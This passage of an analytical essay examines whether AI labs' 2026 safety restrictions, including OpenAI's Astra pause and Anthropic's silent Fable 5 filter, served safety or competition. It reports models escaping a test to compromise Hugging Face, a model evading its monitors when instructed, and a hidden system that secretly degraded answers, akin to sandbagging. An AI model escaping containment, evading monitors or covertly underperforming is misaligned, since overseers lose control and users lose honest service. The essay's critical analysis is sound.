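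On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then disclosed that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. This was partly because, in July, other OpenAI models had escaped a test and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

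By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) described tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working exploits for them. The company had restarted the large training run on 28 August and released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Access to the most advanced hacking functions stayed limited, as with Fable 5.

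OpenAI gave up more than Anthropic visibly did in April. It stopped some of its own research and said the delays and costs were great. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company using safety as a pretext to protect its sales would have little reason to delay its own training.

The pause may also have brought benefits. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed several safety leaders who had recently left the company, and quoted Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom, who thought more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were both expected to go public, and investors may have wanted reassurance after the July incident.

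The published threshold makes it easier to check why OpenAI slowed down than why it resumed. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor. But *Path to Astra* does not state what percentage the model had to reach. OpenAI relied on its own judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, it also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. A company trying only to sell the model would have preferred to leave this out.

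### GPT-5.6, a restriction without an owner

The request to hold back GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, came from the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, citing security, had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, reported that there were 20 partners and quoted a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access one customer at a time.

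OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the release, which it saw as the fastest route to a wide launch. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), however, it argued that such a process should not become the norm because it kept good tools from users and defenders. It also said that the strongest version, Sol, did not reach its Critical threshold, so its reason for limiting the release was the government's request.

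After further government testing, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had described the administration as giving a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Because OpenAI attributed the restriction to the government and the government attributed the decision to OpenAI, a customer who wanted access in June would not have known which of them to challenge about the reason for the restriction.

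The government may well have had a real safety concern. OpenAI reported that, on one benchmark for writing exploits, Sol performed about as well as Mythos Preview with a third of the output. But the administration was still developing its framework for testing new models, so nobody could compare its request with a published standard. Two weeks of testing is a plausible response to a new danger, but it also let officials influence which companies received a valuable product first. Neither the short testing period nor the later release shows whether safety or that influence mattered more.

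### Using a withheld model in private

A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it to build the next one. Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses Claude to develop its models, make them more efficient and build products. A developer keeps this benefit after releasing a model, but withholding the model also prevents competitors' engineers from using it.

Even a brief advantage can be worth having. Suppose a withheld model makes its developer's research 20 per cent faster. In the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, the developer would gain about twelve and a half days of extra research. If the model made research twice as fast, the gain would be 63 days. The more a model speeds up research, the stronger its developer's commercial reason to delay release, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

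A company can have a real safety reason to withhold a model from sale while using it privately. If the danger is that criminals will use the model to break into banks, letting the company's own engineers use it creates much less risk than selling it to strangers. Treating equal dangers alike therefore doesn't rule out private use in this case. But if the danger is that the model will act on its own against its instructions, the company's research computers may be among the worst places to run it, because the model could have access to valuable systems there.

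Anthropic's April announcement was mainly about the danger from criminals and hostile states, so continued internal use was consistent with it. OpenAI said Astra raised both dangers, and if it believed this, it needed to restrict its own work too. The August pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI took the second danger seriously, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was more sincere than Anthropic about the danger from criminals and hostile states.

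In the second half of 2026, the laboratories disagreed openly about the need for a training pause. In June, Anthropic had warned about models improving themselves and called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. In August, days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its own most capable models did not require one if it followed the safeguards in the report. Altman said that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities advanced faster than safety work.

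Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause and argued that laboratories need to take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not stop for a fixed period. Freedman expected the length of such pauses to depend partly on market pressure and partly on how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour internally. By then, both companies were calling their approach "pacing", which can mean anything from a month's halt to slightly slower work.

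### Release criteria that would have narrowed the dispute

Nobody outside Anthropic can establish whether a shortage of chips alone would have kept Mythos Preview from the public in April. The answer is probably in the company's capacity plans and in messages written before the announcement. Some facts published in advance would have made those private records less important:

- **The ability that triggers the restriction.** If Anthropic had named a score for writing exploits, AISLE's test of finding flaws would have had little bearing on the decision. Critics could have asked instead whether other models also reached the score.
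- **A pass mark for safeguards.** Suppose Anthropic had promised a public release once its filters blocked 99 per cent of a fixed set of malicious requests. If they passed in April and the release came in June, danger would not explain the two-month wait.
- **A rule for admission.** With published conditions for joining Project Glasswing, a software maintainer that met them and was refused would have had evidence that something else mattered.
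- **The capacity available.** Outsiders could have tested the shortage explanation if they had known roughly how much computing power the model needed and how much Anthropic had reserved for it.
- **The rules for internal use.** A list of what employees could do with the model, and under what safeguards, would have shown whether Anthropic applied its concerns to itself.

A company may not be able to write all of this down before it knows what a model can do. Carlini and colleagues said that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and that its hacking ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Publishing a pass mark also has risks, since attackers could study the test requests and the company could tune its filters to block those requests and little else.

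Anthropic could have reduced the first risk by publishing hashes of its pass mark and test requests in April, as it did for the unrepaired flaws, and then letting an outside tester check both when it released Fable 5. Attackers would have learned nothing useful, and the company could not have changed the pass mark to suit its supply of chips.

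## Safety restrictions that fall on competitors

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, which brought its Mythos-class abilities to the public but restricted help for other AI developers. Anthropic gave a safety reason, but the developers who stood to lose most were its competitors. Companies whose restrictions disadvantage competitors have made safety arguments to competition authorities for decades, though none of the rulings described here concerned an AI model.

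### The silent restriction on AI developers

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said Fable 5 would pass three kinds of request to the weaker Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised to tell users every time. A fourth kind appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original.

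The passage covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind Claude). Its examples were software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training across many machines, and AI chip design. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but it would give weaker help without telling the user.

Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers. It could alter the user's prompt before the model processed it, add steering vectors (sets of numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning (extra training that changes few of the model's parameters). It estimated that these methods would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

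These small percentages could still mean a large effect on a few customers. If 0.1 per cent of organisations sent 0.1 per cent of the traffic, and all the affected requests came from them, 30 per cent of their requests would get weaker answers. The true share is probably lower, because AI developers use these models more than most customers do.

Researchers began to protest within hours, and Anthropic backed down late the next evening, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Users would now see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and developers who reach the model through their own software would be told why a request was refused.

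Anthropic kept the restriction itself. The revised passage in the *System Card* (2026) gives the same safety reason as before, but replaces the traffic estimate with an assurance that the filters should not affect most AI research. An Anthropic support page also lists the restriction for Fable 5.1, the successor released in September.

### Was the danger real?

Anthropic argues that Fable 5 could speed up other developers whose models would be as dangerous as its own but might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude, but a filter also works against developers who are willing to break a contract, and it affects almost no other customers.

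Critics could point out that, by Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff and had not doubled the company's pace of progress. But a model can save a careless developer months of work without replacing any researchers. Anthropic said that AI was meaningfully speeding up its own work, mostly in carrying out engineering tasks, which are the tasks the restriction covers.

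Outside testers gave some support to the concern about automated research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time and information to be confident. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

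It is less clear that the restriction achieved much. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 made the training about 70 times faster on average, and Opus 4.8, which now handles the flagged requests, made it 33 times faster. But Opus 4.7, an older public model, made it 51 times faster. On this test, a competitor could have kept much of the benefit by using Opus 4.7. However, the model being trained is very small, so the test is weak evidence of how much Fable 5 would help a large laboratory.

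The weakest part of Anthropic's case is the inference that faster development means greater danger. The system card refers readers to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which said it "isn't obvious" whether speeding up AI development in general raises or lowers the overall risk. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. The report listed several ways in which Anthropic might speed up others, including distillation, leaks and the investment that its success attracts, but it did not list customers' use of Claude to write training software.

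The restriction targets developers with weaker safeguards rather than AI development in general, so Anthropic may be right about them and still unsure about the industry as a whole. The danger was plausible, but Anthropic published no evidence about which developers had weaker safeguards or how much Fable 5 would help them, so the size of the danger was largely unknown.

### Did the restriction have to be secret?

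*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for keeping the filter hidden. According to Anthropic, users can reword a request until it gets past a visible filter, so a visible filter has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden filter could have a narrower target and raise few false alarms, which let the company release the model sooner.

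The technical case for silent safeguards is sound. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a mostly critical essay, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had published an automated attack on Anthropic's filters. The attack tries many prompts and uses the filter's response to each one to improve the next. If the only response is a slightly worse answer, the attacker gets much less information from each attempt.

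But the same reasoning applies to hacking and bioweapons, where a successful attack could do more direct harm, and Anthropic made those filters visible. It also replaced the hidden filter within days, accepting more false alarms. So a less restrictive alternative was available. Secrecy mainly allowed an earlier launch, which benefited both customers and Anthropic but was not a safety reason for hiding the filter.

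Secrecy also did harm because users could not complain about blocks they could not see. Anthropic's filters have often blocked innocent requests, and users' complaints have helped to correct them. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, safety researchers could not tell whether their work would set off the filter, and hesitated to use the model at all. Anyone near the boundary who got a bad answer had to wonder whether it was deliberate.

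Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises a broader objection. Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that Claude should make clear where it is failing to help "rather than deceptively sandbagging", which means secretly underperforming. Anthropic had trained the model towards that standard and then added a system around it that did the opposite. Forethought worries that a company could use the same technique to make a model less honest on one subject, or biased towards one government, for a handful of users. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect, and governments might press companies to do it.

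Anthropic disclosed in its system card that the restriction existed, and a company trying to deceive people would have left it out. But knowing that some answers are weaker doesn't help a customer much without knowing which ones.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, took the secrecy as evidence about Anthropic's motive. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted the visible filters for hacking and biology as consistent, though frustrating. He argued that if helping other developers were a similar danger, Anthropic would have treated it the same way, and concluded that this measure had far more to do with the company's competitive position. After the change, he credited Anthropic with fixing a key problem but said it had not regained the trust it had lost.

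Lambert's inference is weaker than his complaint. Secrecy would suit a company whether it wanted to slow careless developers or competitors, because either group would keep relying on the weakened tool instead of switching to a better one. The inconsistency shows that Anthropic had a poor case for hiding the restriction, but it does little to show why Anthropic wanted the restriction.

### Was Anthropic itself bound?

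The restriction did not stop Anthropic from using the model to develop AI. Its staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before the release, and Anthropic describes some of that work, including research on steering models' behaviour. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company decided in August not to release a stronger model, known as Model 2, but was not slowing development broadly.

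Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, said Anthropic had this backwards. In a post quoted by Willison, he proposed that the laboratory with the best model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else kept access. The frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", he argued, and no laboratory would gain a dangerous amount of power over the others.

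Howard's definition doesn't quite work, because the second-placed laboratory could use the leader's model to overtake the leader. That would advance the frontier, and the duty to stop would then pass to the new leader. But he is right that Anthropic's rule, if it worked, slowed everyone else and left the leader's pace unchanged.

Anthropic could reply that the two cases differ because its stated concern is about developers with weak safeguards, and it believes its own are strong. This would be a good answer if the restriction depended on safeguards, but the filter is triggered by the task, so a laboratory with better safeguards than Anthropic's gets the same refusal as a careless one. The system card announces a programme that gives vetted users access to the blocked abilities in biology, but its passage on AI development mentions nothing similar.

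The system card also attributes a second safety benefit to the restriction. Anthropic considers whether its model might undermine research at another laboratory, and cites the restriction as one reason this is unlikely, since competitors now have less incentive to rely on the model. But the same danger exists inside Anthropic, where staff use the model heavily. Anthropic monitors its own use much more closely than it can monitor a customer's, which justifies some difference in treatment but doesn't explain why refusal is the only protection for customers.

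### A company that thinks its own success makes AI safer

Applying the but-for test from American law means asking whether Anthropic would have imposed the restriction on someone who was not a competitor. This is hard to answer because nearly everyone who develops frontier models competes with Anthropic. The best comparison is with universities and nonprofits that train models without selling them. The filter blocks their requests too, which slightly favours the safety explanation, but this may only be because the filter cannot identify who sent a request.

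The restriction's scope also suggests that the motive was not purely commercial. As described, it covered the infrastructure for training large models but not customers who build competing applications, such as coding assistants. A company that only wanted to protect its sales might have restricted those customers too.

Other evidence suggests that competition mattered. *Refusals and fallback*, part of Anthropic's technical documentation, says that a refusal in this category means the request could help build "competing AI models", which the commercial terms restrict. It does not mention developers with weak safeguards. A later part of the system card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards". Neither text shows that the safety reason was an afterthought, since the original passage cited both the danger and the terms.

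Anthropic probably had mixed motives, which even people inside the company may be unable to separate. The February *Risk Report* argues that staying at the frontier lets Anthropic develop safety practices for others to copy and advise governments with more authority. It adds that the company does not want to keep this position at all costs. People who sincerely believe that Anthropic's position helps safety will see a competitor's setback as good for safety as well as for business. That belief may be correct, but it could justify almost anything that keeps Anthropic ahead, so a reviewer needs separate evidence before treating the company's lead as a safety benefit.

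### Bans on competing use

Anthropic's contracts forbid much more than the filter blocks. In June, *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quoted consumer terms that prohibit developing "any products or services that compete with our Services" and specifically mention training AI models. Read literally, the terms could cover much ordinary AI research. Such bans are common. OpenAI's 2023 business terms barred customers from using the model's output to develop competing models, with exceptions such as private tools for classifying data.

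A ban on distillation is narrower than a ban on competing use, which can also stop a developer from asking for help with its own training software. Fable 5 has separate filters for the two.

The safety reason is stronger for distillation, because a copy may have much of the original's ability and none of its safeguards. The commercial reason is stronger too, because the copy can compete with the original and costs far less to develop. A ban on distillation is therefore easy to justify and can easily hide a commercial motive. In Interconnects, Lambert suspects that companies could prevent more copying than they do, but only by making their products less useful. He thinks researchers would be more sympathetic if companies said so.

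The developer of an open-weight model has to rely on the licence to restrict who can use it. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to ask for separate permission, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. The threshold is based on a company's size and has no obvious connection with danger. It affects only a few very large companies, most of them Meta's competitors.

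Google's terms for Gemma 3, an open-weight model released in 2025, reserved the right to restrict use, "remotely or otherwise", if Google reasonably believed a user was violating the terms. But Google has no practical way to disable a copy on a user's own machine, so for those users the clause is mostly a threat of legal action.

A licence's restrictions can change from one release to the next. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred developers from using the model's output to improve other language models. The Llama 3.1 licence allowed this, provided that the name of any such model they distributed began with "Llama". Meta now wanted publicity in return. A naming requirement seems unlikely to make the practice safer, which suggests that the earlier ban was not about safety.

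### How competition law treats a safety defence

*Hilti v. Commission* (1991) is the closest precedent for a company that restricts its competitors in the name of safety. Hilti made nail guns powered by explosive cartridges. Smaller companies sold nails that fitted these guns, and Hilti made it difficult for customers to buy its cartridges without also buying its nails. It argued that its competitors' nails were dangerous. The European Commission fined Hilti for abusing a dominant position, and the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the decision.

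The judges observed that Britain, where the dispute arose, had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and that Hilti had never asked those authorities to act. They said a dominant company's role did not include removing products from the market because it considered them dangerous, whether or not it was right. They did not find that the competitors' nails were safe.

The ruling is useful as a matter of both evidence and principle. A company that truly fears a competitor's product has good reason to report it, so failing to report it makes the fear less believable. The ruling also takes the decision away from the company that profits from it.

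In its 2021 report to Congress on repair restrictions, the US Federal Trade Commission examined manufacturers' claim that they kept parts, manuals and diagnostic software from independent repair shops partly for safety, since a damaged lithium-ion battery can catch fire. The danger is real, but the Commission found that manufacturers had not supported their claim that authorised repairers took more care. Without evidence of such a difference, a danger common to both groups doesn't justify restricting only one of them.

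The EU's Digital Markets Act puts the burden of proof on the company that wants the safety restriction. It makes the largest digital platforms, known as gatekeepers, open parts of their systems to competitors. A gatekeeper may still protect the integrity of its system, but only with measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and that it has duly justified. In March 2025 the European Commission specified how Apple had to open nine iPhone features to other companies' devices, such as headphones and smartwatches. Apple objected that this would endanger its users' privacy and security, and challenged the decision in court. The Act entitles competitors to the same features that Apple's own devices use, so Apple's treatment of competitors can be compared with its treatment of its own devices.

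American courts were much more receptive to Apple's security argument. In *Epic v. Apple*, Epic, the maker of Fortnite, challenged the rule that iPhone users could get apps only through Apple's own store. Apple replied that its review of every app, done partly by people, protected users from malicious software. A trial judge accepted this defence in 2021, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2023. Although Epic had shown that the rule harmed competition, it also had to prove that a less restrictive system would work virtually as well without costing much more. Epic pointed to Apple's Mac computers, which can run apps from outside Apple's store, but did not persuade the judges that a similar system would protect iPhone users equally well.

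Europe and America differ mainly in who has to prove what. Uncertainty about the alternatives helped Apple in the American case but would count against it under the European wording. Neither outcome proves whether Apple was sincere.

A later stage of the American case shows why a company should not get general credit for one good defence. Apple lost on a separate rule, which stopped developers from telling users about other ways to pay, and the judge ordered it to allow links to outside websites. In 2025 she held Apple in contempt for evading that order. Internal messages showed a manager recommending the words "external website" for a warning screen because they sounded scary and executives would love them. Apple had a sound security reason for reviewing apps, but that did not justify scaring customers away from a cheaper way to pay.

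### Applying these tests to Fable 5

None of these rules clearly governs Fable 5. *Hilti* concerned a dominant company, whereas Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google, among others. The Digital Markets Act's duties to open operating systems do not cover a model's help with AI research. Courts are also reluctant to make a company help its competitors, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the US Supreme Court confirmed that American companies have no duty to do so, with narrow exceptions. Anthropic could probably have refused openly on commercial grounds.

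As tests of the safety reason, however, they are still informative. This is how they would probably come out:

| Test | Silent version | Visible version |
|---|---|---|
| *Hilti*: the company leaves the danger to the authorities | Fails | Unclear |
| Repair report: evidence shows that competitors are less careful | Fails | Fails |
| Digital Markets Act: the company proves strict necessity | Fails | Probably fails |
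| *Epic v. Apple*: the challenger proves that an alternative works as well | Probably fails | Probably passes |

The visible version is hard to judge under *Hilti* because there was no obvious authority to approach. Britain had officials who could ban a dangerous nail, but no comparable body certified whether an AI developer's safeguards were good enough. Anthropic therefore has a better excuse than Hilti had for acting alone, though it could still have published the safeguards it expected of others or asked a government institute to assess them. The silent version fails because the lack of a regulator doesn't justify hiding the restriction from the customers it affects.

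The repair report's test is the hardest for Anthropic to pass. The company said other developers might lack comparable safeguards, a reasonable fear about some of them, but it restricted all of them without giving evidence about any particular one.

Under the European standard, Anthropic would have to explain why it could not offer vetted access to developers with good safeguards, as it did to biologists. It might answer that competitors are much harder to vet than biologists because they will not show each other their security arrangements. An independent assessor could solve part of that problem. Under the American standard, the challenger would have to prove that such vetting would work nearly as well and cost little more, and nobody had tried it. The silent version of the restriction is harder to defend because Anthropic itself provided an alternative when it switched to visible refusals.

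Openly refusing to help competitors would have been ordinary commercial behaviour, and would have made Anthropic look less principled but more candid. By citing safety, Anthropic risked making other safety claims less credible. Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told his followers that the episode greatly strengthened the case that AI safety was hype to justify "monopolistic behavior by labs". One questionable restriction can't show that the dangers are invented, but Ball was describing how people would react, and that should matter to a company that needs the public to believe its future warnings.

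### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, heads of leading laboratories called for slower gains in AI capabilities. Anthropic had already said in its June warning about self-improving models that slowing the technology "would likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause, but would not pause alone. It said the least cautious developers would catch up without worldwide coordination.

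Critics say such calls protect the companies already in front. A leader that persuades everyone to slow down keeps its best customers for longer and can spend less on the next model. New rules may also cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. Leaders also tend to make these calls once they have something worth protecting. On this view, a general slowdown would do for the leading laboratories as a group what the Fable 5 restriction did for Anthropic.

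The most important reply is that a slowdown can also bind the company that asks for it, and may cost that company more than anyone else. Whether it does so depends on the design. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its nearest competitor, and both are moving at the same speed:

- If a rule sets a ceiling at the leader's present level, the competitor catches up in six months.
- If a rule halves the leader's speed alone, the competitor catches up in a year.
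- If a rule halves everyone's speed, the competitor needs a year just to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader has moved on.

The first two designs reduce the leader's advantage, while the third prolongs it. A laboratory head who calls for a slowdown without saying which design they mean therefore gives outsiders little evidence of their motive. Support for a ceiling on the laboratory's own next model would be much better evidence. Anthropic's objection to pausing while others continue is a fair point about safety, since a careless developer might take the lead, but a company that wanted to keep its lead would say the same.

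Another reply is that some researchers and campaigners with no model to sell have also been asking for a slowdown for years. As with Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, the details of the rule deserve the closest look, especially any exemption for models the leaders have already trained.

The laboratories must also be careful how they coordinate. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, careless work and so to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that competitors could not defend an agreement to suppress it by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

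A private agreement among laboratories to slow their research would face the same objection, since it would be justified by the claim that competition makes them careless. An agreement on shared safety tests would have a better chance, because companies could still compete to build the best model that passed. A laboratory may also slow down on its own, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

Asking a government to impose the slowdown avoids most of the legal difficulty. American antitrust law generally lets companies lobby for rules that would hurt their competitors, even when they intend that harm. Going to the government is also roughly what the judges in *Hilti* wanted a worried company to do. A public request leaves the decision to officials who can demand the evidence, hear from smaller developers and make the rule apply to the companies that asked for it. The filter in Fable 5 took effect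 without any of those steps.

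## Exceptions in company safety policies and transparency laws

Anthropic said it restricted Fable 5 to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. AI companies give a similar reason for keeping information secret, since a document that helps the public judge a danger may also help a competitor build a stronger model. Some companies have also written clauses that relax their safety duties when a competitor is close behind. Each kind of exception is defensible alone, but together they can prevent outsiders from checking whether a company kept its promise.

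### From safety reasons to mixed ones

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this. It gave no commercial reason for publishing less. The GPT-4 technical report, from March 2023, cited both competition and safety for leaving out the model's size and design, the hardware, the training data and the training method. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, but showed users only a summary of the reasoning. The company's reasons included competitive advantage, users' experience and the option of monitoring the raw text for signs of misbehaviour.

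OpenAI admitted to mixed motives, so neither of the later explanations looks like a pretext. But when a company gives two reasons for a set of omissions, readers can't tell which reason applies to which omission. A competitor could learn something about how to match GPT-4 from its parameter count, but the number is almost useless to a criminal. The safety reason is more plausible for the training method, which a careless developer could copy.

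Companies now publish much more about the dangers of their models. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition also covered Model 2, which it had decided not to release. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI planned to publish reports on its safeguards, as well as on capabilities, with each new model. But the companies still keep most of their methods secret. Anthropic's policy forbids outside reviewers from revealing a model's architecture, cost or size, and OpenAI withheld much the same details in 2023.

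### What a developer may remove before publication

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them redact it where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. The developer must keep the redacted information for five years.

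This is much tighter than the invented clause because the grounds are specific, readers learn that something is missing, and the evidence is kept for a later investigation. The law also uses "necessary" without "considers", so a court could decide for itself whether a redaction was needed. The separate ground for trade secrets lets a developer say it is protecting its business, so it has less need to invent a danger.

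New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed redactions on similar grounds, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask to see the text with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

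Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. But they must give the full documents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, unless national security law prevents it.

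| Rule | What the public gets | Who gets the full text | Who can act on a bad redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The framework, with redactions described | Nobody automatically | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | The safety protocol, with redactions | Two state authorities, on request | New York's attorney general |
| EU Code | A summary, where needed | The AI Office | The AI Office |
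| Anthropic's policy | The Risk Report, with redactions disclosed | At least 200 employees, the board and, in some cases, an outside reviewer | The reviewer can criticise it publicly but not reverse it |

None of these rules gives an ordinary reader a procedure for contesting a redaction. In California, only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, considers too small to deter companies of this size. The attorney general also doesn't routinely receive the full text, so no one checks a redaction until somebody suspects it is improper. The European regulator can compare the full text with the published version without waiting for a complaint, although Europeans outside the AI Office see less than Californians do.

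In July 2026, Anthropic began requiring itself to disclose each redaction in a Risk Report. It also relaxed its rule on internal access, so that it must show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance. It explained that some information was sensitive enough to restrict within a growing company. The permitted grounds for redaction include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, but the list is explicitly not exhaustive.

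#### Leaving things out without redacting them

A redaction rule covers only text that a company writes and then removes. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. Yet the Risk Report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

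A company can also write a separate, less detailed document to comply with the law. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. OpenAI also has a separate document for the Californian and European rules, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026).

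Companies have a legitimate reason to keep two documents. If a law penalises a company for breaking its own promises, a careful company will make fewer of them in the document the law covers. But the clauses about competitors are in the voluntary policies, so SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework may not apply to them. The law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the framework.

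### The AI Act's exclusion for national security

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that governments or private companies supply or use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion removes the system from the Act altogether, whereas the redaction rules only let a developer withhold part of a document. The Act does not require the supplier or user to show that complying would have endangered anyone, or to give a regulator reasons.

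The word "exclusively" is the main protection against abuse. If a police force uses a military surveillance system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. A company therefore can't exempt a commercial model by also selling it to an army.

It is less clear who would check a false claim that a system has no other use, since the evidence may be secret. In *Privacy International* (2020), a case about the bulk collection of communications data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government does not escape EU law merely by stating that a measure protects national security. That case concerned privacy law, which has differently worded exclusions, so it doesn't settle how judges would read the AI Act. But it suggests that they would want to decide for themselves whether the exclusion applies, much as the WTO panel did with Russia's claim.

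### Duties that depend on competitors

METR found in December 2025 that nine of twelve published company policies had conditions for halting deployment of a dangerous model, and eight had conditions for halting development. A competition exception, which relaxes a safety duty because of what competitors are doing, can leave such a promise with little practical effect.

In April 2025, OpenAI added its competition exception, whose key words are "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). To use it, OpenAI must meet the strict conditions described earlier, including publicly acknowledging any adjustment, and must share information to support its claim that it is still more protective than the other developer. The clause is therefore difficult to use in complete secrecy, but OpenAI decides whether it has confirmed the other developer's failings rigorously enough.

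The clause appears in version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI has just stopped some of its own training, so it may well want stricter rules, but the rewrite could also loosen the clause.

Anthropic's policy approaches the problem from the other side, by stating when competition does *not* excuse it from delaying. The July 2026 edition covers two situations:

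- **Anthropic is ahead.** The duty described earlier, to delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, applies when only Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will soon have one.
- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then delay as needed until its own precautions match theirs.

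These duties leave a large gap. If Anthropic and two competitors are about equally advanced and one competitor is careless, neither duty applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and not every competitor is careful. This may be the most likely situation, and according to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote the policy in February mainly because it worried about careless competitors. Under the policy, Anthropic would still strongly consider a pause in such cases, but isn't required to pause.

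The first duty also requires stronger proof to begin than to end. It begins only when Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, but ends as soon as the company stops believing that its lead is significant. A drafter who wanted the duty to last would have reversed these standards, or at least used the same one for both. As an internal check, if a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

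### A trigger that outsiders cannot see

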